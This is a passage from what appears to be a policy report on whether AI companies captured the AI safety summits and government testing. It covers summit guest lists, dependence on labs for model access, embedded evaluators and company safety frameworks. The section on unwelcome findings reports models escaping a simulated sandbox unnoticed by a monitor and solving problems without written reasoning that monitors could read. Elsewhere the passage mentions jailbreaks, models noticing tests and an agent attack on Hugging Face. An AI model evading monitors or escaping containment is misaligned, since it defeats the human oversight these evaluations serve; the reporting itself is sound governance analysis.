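Parts of these summaries are hard to reconcile with complete capture, although the companies may have been happy to accept them because they were not binding. Schaake's group concluded that existing frontier AI threatened democracy, human rights and equality. The group on loss of control suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development. The group on the developers' own safety policies, chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, agreed that these policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards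 and regulate".

The second day was smaller. Sunak first met a few governments and international bodies, including the United States, the EU and the UN, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). He then held a session with companies, academics and civil society on testing models before release. Kak spoke that day. Donelan met other ministers in parallel. British ministers chaired all three sessions summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

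The main text of the second day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, lists as participants ten countries, the EU and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It lists no university or civil-society group, although the government confirmed in its summary of the summit that civil society attended the leaders' meeting.

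This has an innocent explanation, since the statement is about governments testing companies' models, and AI Now had no models to offer and no authority to test them. But Kak had also called for enforceable consequences when a test finds harm, and the statement contains none. Her speech had no visible effect on it. Whether the companies' presence affected it is harder to tell, because outsiders don't know what earlier drafts contained.

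China was also absent from the second day's talks on testing, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. Sunak said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit while protecting Britain against risks. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, but neither is among the ten companies named in the statement. The American laboratories thus had two fewer large competitors in the talks, on national security grounds that governments had raised for years without the laboratories' help.

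### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit did not bring the change in attendees that Kak had hoped for. The table compares the official Bletchley list with the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list. The Bletchley figures omit the host, while the Seoul figures include both hosts.

| Organisations listed | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
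| Industry | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral bodies | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 120 | 50 |

Seoul's attendance list was much shorter than Bletchley's. Industry kept its share, while academia and civil society lost half of theirs. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended again, but AI Now, Mozilla and the Algorithmic Justice League did not. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* states that the hosts followed the same invitation list as at Bletchley and calls the event a "mini summit". If the invitation list was the same, many critics may have stayed away by choice or for lack of money, though the attendance lists don't show why they were absent.

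According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, a few participants in the leaders' video session on the first day were to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises. CSIS describes a select group of companies doing so. The Prime Minister of Canada listed those present as the G7 countries, Singapore, the UN, the OECD and organisations that develop AI, "such as Meta, OpenAI, and Samsung". So the companies reported on their own conduct to heads of government, apparently without an independent critic there to question them.

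Academics and campaigners could attend the ministers' session the next day. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named ten companies in its note on that session and added only that "many others from academia and civil society" had come.

Six South Korean groups had already complained about their own exclusion. Their joint statement, in Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024), welcomed international talks on AI risk but called the organisation of the summit opaque. They said the hosts had not invited civil-society groups critical of the Korean government's AI policy. The official list supports their claim, since the only Korean entries under academia and civil society are two universities.

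The Korean groups were also angry with their science ministry, which had defended the lack of penalties in a draft AI law by warning that "excessive regulation" might stifle the industry. As in Britain, officials who wanted investment may have sided with the industry without being lobbied.

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, attended the Paris summit in February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes a week of events, with a scientific conference, a weekend of culture for the public and a forum at the Grand Palais for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit* reports that businesses and investors also met on the last day at Station F, a large start-up campus. France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments.

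The summit was now larger, which gave campaigners less cause to complain about access, but it was no more inclined to regulate, and they complained more about its content. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that had signed the 2023 letter, objected in *AI Summit* to the "uncritical embrace" of AI and a shift towards deregulation. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* argued that the meeting should have promoted alternatives to massive models in the hands of a few companies, and reported that the group had joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil-society organisations.

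### New Delhi

India's summit drew far more people. Its organisers recorded 600,000 participants in February 2026, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), though that figure presumably includes visitors to the exhibition. The paper also reports complaints of "corporate capture" and of the physical exclusion of civil society. Both complaints are compatible with such high attendance if the sessions with heads of government were closed.

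Apar Gupta, the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, estimated in The Wire that government bodies organised about 40 percent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 percent. Some of those companies and associations were also sponsors. Chief executives had their own roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but civil society had no session of similar prestige with access to heads of state.

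Gupta's figures deserve some caution. *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) was published before the summit opened, so he counted what was on the programme, not what took place. Other critical accounts rely on the same organisation, the Internet Freedom Foundation. Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi’s Lost Opportunity* cites the foundation's analysis of the official and side events, and JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) quotes the foundation alongside Amnesty, which complained about the lack of concrete commitments.

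The share of sessions is also a weak measure of influence. An hour with the prime minister could matter far more to a company than ten panels on its own products with no minister in the audience. Nadesalingam's opinion piece on the treatment of universities, *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, gives Gupta some support on that point. Narendra Modi met the heads of Indian technology companies before the summit and held a separate roundtable with chief executives, but held no equivalent meeting with academics. Nadesalingam estimates that about 150 academics attended, compared with "many hundreds" of people from industry, but gives no source for either number.

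Civil society groups did take part in the India AI Impact Summit. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes two days of events that brought campaigners and academics to New Delhi to comment on the government's themes. These events had their own sponsors, ranked from platinum to bronze, so sponsorship alone is poor evidence that a sponsor controlled the discussion. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, organised a meeting on public data with the Australian government on the sidelines of the summit. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits the summit with new openings for groups from poorer countries, but concludes that people outside governments and companies still had little power over agendas and outcomes.

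Some critics have since looked back on Bletchley more kindly. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* calls it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but argues that it came closest to concrete commitments and to putting the companies face to face with their critics. This counts against the idea that a longer guest list would cure capture. A small group of critics who could speak directly to Altman and a prime minister may have mattered more than thousands of visitors at an exhibition.

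AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay for the New Delhi summit, questioned whether civil society should keep attending, asking "Should we even engage?" It suggested that groups holding companies to account had more power in national politics and in local disputes over data centres than they did at the summits. If those groups stop attending, later guest lists will contain fewer critics, and anyone who measures capture by counting names will see more of it even if the hosts excluded nobody.

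### The lunch in Évian

The most exclusive meeting of AI executives and governments took place outside the AI summit series. On 17 June 2026, Emmanuel Macron hosted a working lunch on AI, closed to the press, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Its official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, according to Chan (2026) in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

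According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Donald Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. When Amodei, Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta posed for photographs with Macron, they sat in the chair that a visiting president or prime minister would normally occupy.

Besides the three leading laboratories, Chan's list of expected guests includes one smaller company from each G7 country other than the United States: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. That looks like governments bringing their national champions, and it would have been a poor setting for the large laboratories to seek rules against small ones. But none of the guests whom Chan and Axios name came from a university, a union or a campaign group. At Bletchley, Kak had at least been able to answer the executives in front of the ministers.

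Little public information exists about the lunch, and some of it comes from the companies. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) relied largely on Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for its account of the discussion, because the other companies did not immediately comment. He described growing agreement on an American-led forum for safety standards, which Altman and Hassabis both supported at the lunch. Trump called the meeting "excellent".

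In remarks that Axios later confirmed, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." That does not sound like a request for companies to regulate themselves, though a sceptic could answer that it is easy to say over lunch. Altman's separate meetings with many of the heads of state are better evidence of the companies' position that day. In those meetings, the leaders repeatedly told him that their countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

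## Government dependence on the labs for model access and expertise

The heads of government who told Altman in Évian that they wanted dependable partners had a practical reason. A government that doubts a company's claims about its own model can't easily check them, because the company holds the model and nearly everything else an inspector would want to see. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to do this kind of checking, but the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has always depended on the companies' cooperation. This dependence gives companies a possible way to influence officials without lobbying them.

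### What a tester needs

A company that keeps its model closed holds the weights, the model's trained parameters, on its own servers. Outsiders can usually query the model only after release and through the company's safeguards. This access is enough for some tests. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes April 2024 tests of publicly available models in which even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, got past the safeguards. Harder tests require things that only the developer can supply.

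| What the tester needs | What it is for | How the company could use its control |
|---|---|---|
| A version without safeguards | Measuring what the model could do for someone who gets round them | Offer only the commercial version, which looks safer |
| A pre-release version | Finding problems while there is still time to fix them or delay the launch | Hand it over days before launch, or give it to another country's testers instead |
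| Internal results and training records | Checking the company's own claims and seeing what happened during training | Share them on condition that the tester publishes little |
| Computing power | Running the model through thousands of long tasks | Set the quota, or supply it free and so become a sponsor |
| Conversations with staff | Learning what the data mean and what they leave out | Choose which employees may talk |

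Testing a finished model shortly before release misses a good deal even when the company cooperates. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists the gaps. A model can do damage inside the company long before launch, many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo argued that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right. It means that better testing requires more cooperation from the developer, and so more dependence on it.

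A company doesn't have to threaten anyone to benefit from this. Suppose an institute has a finding that would embarrass a company. Publishing it in full is worth *B* to the public, the company's future cooperation is worth *V*, and publication raises the chance of losing that cooperation by *p*. An institute that cares only about the public will still soften the finding if

*p* × *V* > *B*

If ten future tests are each worth as much as this finding, a 5 percent risk of losing all ten is an expected loss of half a finding, so the institute should publish. At a 20 percent risk, the expected loss is two findings, and the institute should withhold this one. Carpenter and Moss would probably not call this capture, because the company has done nothing, but the public would learn less, and outsiders would see only a mild report.

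A company that withdraws access after a bad report also takes a risk, because people will suspect that it has something to hide, especially if its rivals keep cooperating.

### The promises of 2023

Companies offered access before the Bletchley summit. In June 2023, the month after he met the heads of the three leading laboratories, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Sunak announced that they would give British researchers early access to their models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*).

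Gary Marcus, a scientist who had testified beside Altman in the Senate, warned of regulatory capture in *Two models of AI oversight*. He said governments were posing with "the tech moguls they seek to regulate" while independent scientists were missing. He thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but said this didn't matter because the rules governments wrote were what counted.

At Bletchley the companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", according to the ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). The minister also welcomed companies' commitments to let the new institute test models before release. The agreement set no deadline or penalty and didn't define "appropriate". It didn't specify whether testers would see weights or internal results, or whether a company would delay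 a launch if a test went badly. Governments promised to develop their own testing only "depending on their circumstances".

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with the institute. People who read the announcement quickly could easily have believed the companies had promised more than they had.

Five months later, Manancourt, Volpicelli and Chatterjee reported in Politico that the arrangement was not working. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and neither had let the institute test them first, according to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without such a test. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute access before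 a release.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His complaint about duplicated tests was reasonable, since a company that had to satisfy thirty governments in turn would launch very slowly, but Meta was also choosing which institute would examine it.

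A month later, the institute gave a positive public account, reporting "real engagement from the leading companies" and saying that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. It did not name the model or its developer. The two accounts are compatible, because the institute had tested a model but was still well short of what ministers had announced.

This episode fits poorly with the entry-barrier version of the capture charge, because companies that wanted compulsory testing as a burden on their rivals had a chance to show that testing worked, and most passed it up. It fits the weak-rules version better, because the companies got credit for a promise in November and faced no penalty when they hadn't kept it by April. But nothing in the reporting suggests that they planned this, and a new institute that was still hiring may have been hard to work with.

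### Agreements with single companies

Access improved after the Politico report, as governments turned to separate deals with each company. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch and published the results.

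The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both went beyond safety. The government wanted to explore how Claude could improve public services, and it discussed investment in data centres with OpenAI. It was therefore examining companies whose products it might buy and whose investment it wanted.

| Arrangement | What is voluntary | What stays private | What the company receives |
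|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Everything | Practical terms, if the parties had any | Public credit, and a part in planning the tests |
| American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | The companies' decision to sign | The government announced a summary of the terms | Feedback on how to make its models safer |
| British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Everything; neither memorandum binds in law | The published texts contain no terms for testing a particular model | Talks about using its products in government, and in OpenAI's case about data centres |
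| British test of Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic's decision to give access | The model, which Anthropic withheld from the public | Expert findings, which security specialists widely cited |

Mythos is the best example of how much access can matter. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Every other government had to rely on what Anthropic, Britain and the United States chose to publish.

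Britain's good relations with Anthropic gave it knowledge that a more hostile government might not have received, and an official deciding how strictly to regulate the company could hardly forget this. In June the American government blocked foreigners from using Mythos, so a foreign tester may need Washington's goodwill as well as Anthropic's.

### Where the experts come from

When Ian Hogarth, the British team's chair, arrived in June 2023, the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Some of its leaders had worked for the companies it would test. Geoffrey Irving, a research director, had been at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had been at OpenAI.

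Wei and colleagues list the revolving door, in which people move between an industry and the offices that oversee it, among the ways that firms influence officials. It influences officials through the hope of a future job. Cultural capture, in which officials share the industry's assumptions, doesn't depend on that incentive. A former OpenAI researcher may be strict with OpenAI and still assume that a model is safe if it passes the kind of test OpenAI invented.

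Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and an examiner who hasn't may not know what to ask for. If the institute had refused to hire anyone who had worked at a lab, the companies might have misled it more easily.

Keeping such people is also hard. Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke (2024) reported in *Rishi bides his time on AI* that the institute lost two of its best-known hires in February 2024, when it was three months old. Civil service pay can't match a laboratory's salary and shares, and the shares are probably the bigger problem for independence. An official who still owns part of a former employer can lose money if its model does badly in a test, so it mattered that the British government said nothing about Paul Christiano's interest in OpenAI.

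Governments can also lend experts to each other. Britain's partnership with the Canadian institute allows secondments, so the two public bodies can share scarce staff without borrowing any from a company.

### Unwelcome findings

By the end of 2026, testers had published enough about the companies to show whether dependence had made the testers timid. On 2 December, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that read what an AI agent does and writes so that they can stop it before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

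According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is much less useful if the model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down.

The institute also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. These figures exclude rounds in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the total for Mythos 5.2. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent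 of all rounds there. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which an outsider could hardly have obtained without Anthropic's help.

The institute published such numbers with the names included, although fear of losing access would have given it good reason to leave out the numbers, or at least the names. Anthropic did not visibly retaliate, and two days later its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, told a parliamentary committee that the company greatly valued its work with the institute.

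This evidence has limits. The institute did not ask anyone to delay a product, so its findings did the companies little harm. It also reported a result of 32 percent for a newer model code-named DERWENT without disclosing who made it. A company may well insist on anonymity for an unreleased model, but readers can't connect the result with a product they might use.

### METR's redacted assessment

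METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has had deeper access to a company than any published government test. In May 2026 it had already reviewed an Anthropic report that claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other errors, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

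According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. They held about fifteen interviews there and saw training metrics and scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model usage), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

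METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic had told the public in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

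In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety rules.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to state its main conclusions freely, to reveal that redactions had happened, and to say whether its findings depended on them. But it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

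The verdict on Anthropic was unfavourable despite the redactions, which prevented anyone else from checking it. Investors may still be pleased that the company is improving twice as fast as before.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, writing that the details were "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

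This is the clearest example of dependence in the record, because elected legislators asked Anthropic for evidence about a risk it calls serious, and it refused. White's reason could be sincere. If the details would help rivals move faster, someone who wanted AI development to slow down would also withhold them. But the details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so safety and commercial motives would lead to the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which was responsible. White's reason is also a stronger argument against publication than against a confidential briefing for a few MPs.

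In the same letter, White mentioned that Amodei wanted a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. To set one, legislators would need to know how fast that self-improvement is going, and the companies they would be limiting have the best evidence.

### Assessors inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, both leading laboratories promised to let outsiders work within their offices. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see this material and share their conclusions. It wanted the evaluators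 to be independent, which included owning no shares in the company.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. What OpenAI announced two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was a set of narrower pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published its conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and said plainly that they were not comparable to an employee's access:

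- its staff have six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI approves each of them beforehand;
- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce;
- OpenAI decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused;
- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions;
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

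The last condition matters most because Apollo had argued that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, and the public will learn nothing about that use directly from Transluce. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so OpenAI has accepted that some overseers outside its management should see it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to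 confirm something, Apollo may say so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She said employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

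Goodfire is harder to see as an overseer because it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find faults in training runs, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. He also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion, which suggests that it is not simply for sale.

### Is the dependence capture?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too little distance from the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

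Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison was misleading, and that is hard to dispute when it comes to authority. A bank supervisor's power comes from a statute, and the bank can't make the supervisor leave, while METR's power comes from an agreement with the company.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its November findings. The complaint about social ties now looks weaker, since METR was evidently still willing to say that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold. But the complaint about authority looks stronger, because METR could not make Anthropic release the evidence.

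Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, raised a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. The public can trust a financial audit of secret accounts because it trusts the standards the auditor applies. AI evaluators have no such standards, and Cotra argued that people can't develop them while they rely on judgements they can't inspect. Six weeks later, METR had to publish a judgement that the public couldn't inspect.

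The other reading is that access on a company's terms is better than none, and under current law testers can rarely get access on other terms. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms on principle, the public would still have the August statement that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. If the British institute had refused to sign agreements with companies, it would be testing only released models. Critics who describe this dependence as capture need to explain what the testers should have done instead.

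The record shows that companies decide how much outsiders can prove, and that their cooperation has come in place of legal duties. Politicians can point to testing when asked why no law requires it, but the testing continues only while the companies agree to it. This matches part of the weak-rules version of the critique, but it doesn't show that the companies offered access in order to avoid a law. The record contains no case of officials dropping a finding or a planned law to keep a company's cooperation. Such a case would settle the matter, but it would be hard to discover.

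### Remedies

Sunak said in an interview that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework," according to The Star, but the institute he had created could not make them submit their models for testing. The most direct remedy would be a legal right of access, which several bills would create. A company could then no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model, so *p* in the calculation above would fall close to zero. Separate rules would still be needed to provide examiners who know what to look for and to decide what they may publish.

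Legislators could also use powers they already have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full METR report. This would cover only one document at one company, but Congress would find out whether the redactions hid anything that legislators ought to know.

Public computing power would only partly reduce governments' dependence on the labs. By 2024, Britain had announced £1.5 billion for computing in government and universities. With enough computing power, an institute can examine any open-weight model without asking permission, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers. Governments could also reduce their dependence slightly by paying for tokens instead of accepting them free.

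Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Money is a concern in some cases, but METR and Transluce already refuse payment from the companies they assess and still can't publish everything they want to. Funding would help more with government staffing, since higher pay could keep people who now leave.

Marcus's 2023 proposal went furthest. He wanted governments to approve any AI system before large-scale use and to require independent audits afterwards. This would make companies depend on governments, because they would need approval to deploy their systems widely and so would have a strong reason to supply weights, records and staff. It would also be a form of licensing, which LeCun and Ng feared would shut out small and open developers, and legislators would have to decide how large a developer must be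 to need a licence.

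## Whether the summits ratified industry self-regulation

Companies' summit promises, like government testing, last only as long as the companies agree to them. Critics who hold the weak-rules version of the charge think the summits mainly gave official approval to rules the industry had written for itself. This is fairly easy to check because most of the summit texts share one idea, the safety framework, which is a company's own document saying which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and two years later the idea was in European and Californian rules.

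### From a company's website to a government's advice

Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic put its own model, Claude, at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give a would-be attacker no more practical help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. The company promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert attackers found that it posed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It had not yet defined level 4.

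Anthropic's policy required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safety work. The policy defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic told customers the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". It hoped to start a "race to the top" among laboratories and give "useful inspiration to policymakers".

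The idea came from outside the industry, however. Anthropic credited it to ARC Evals, now called METR, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also dates it to METR's work in 2023. In Yandle's terms, it came from a Baptist. This makes it harder to argue that companies invented frameworks to keep legislators away, although they could still have adopted them for their own reasons.

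The British government adopted the idea quickly. In September Donelan, the technology secretary, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. The same day the government published its own list of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six of its nine headings covered subjects on which many leading companies had already made promises in July 2023, at the White House's request. The first heading, "responsible capability scaling", was new.

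The government presented one company's practice as an emerging norm. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". But Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had not released its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document.

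Officials added suggestions of their own. They proposed defining thresholds precisely enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They wanted companies to tell the authorities when that happened and again before releasing the model, and they suggested independent audits. Each measure would have taken some control away from the companies, but none was compulsory. The government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it thought the companies "best placed to determine their applicability".

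Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to Donelan's request, that it was "heartened" by the government's support for capability scaling. It wanted every frontier developer to adopt a capability scaling policy.

The October paper also redefined "frontier AI". In September the government had defined the term by danger to public safety. The new definition covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which is close to the definition the industry's Frontier Model Forum had used in July. The companies' promises in Seoul repeat the October wording almost exactly.

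### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

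*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA has reproduced, contains eight numbered commitments. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds.

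This was the strongest promise any company had made at a summit. Anthropic had spoken of a temporary pause, and the British government's paper had spoken only of preparing for one. The governments had also persuaded companies from six countries to accept a document whose central idea had been Anthropic's alone eight months earlier.

The qualifications are just as important. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. They need not publish details that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Above all, their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", as long as they publish their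 reasons.

Some of the British officials' October advice became weaker in Seoul. They had advised companies to notify the authorities at two set moments, but in Seoul the companies promised to share more detailed information with trusted actors, again "as appropriate". The officials had also wanted several observers to be able to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the companies agreed only that it "should be possible to assess" this. The earlier drafts are not public, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether companies asked for the softer wording. It would be surprising if they hadn't, but officials can also be more demanding in advice that nobody has to follow than in a promise that 16 companies have to sign.

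Computer Weekly asked the British science department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The UK government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The next day, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join them. Shared thresholds would have moved the most important decision in any safety framework, how much risk is too much, from companies to governments.

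### Paris and New Delhi

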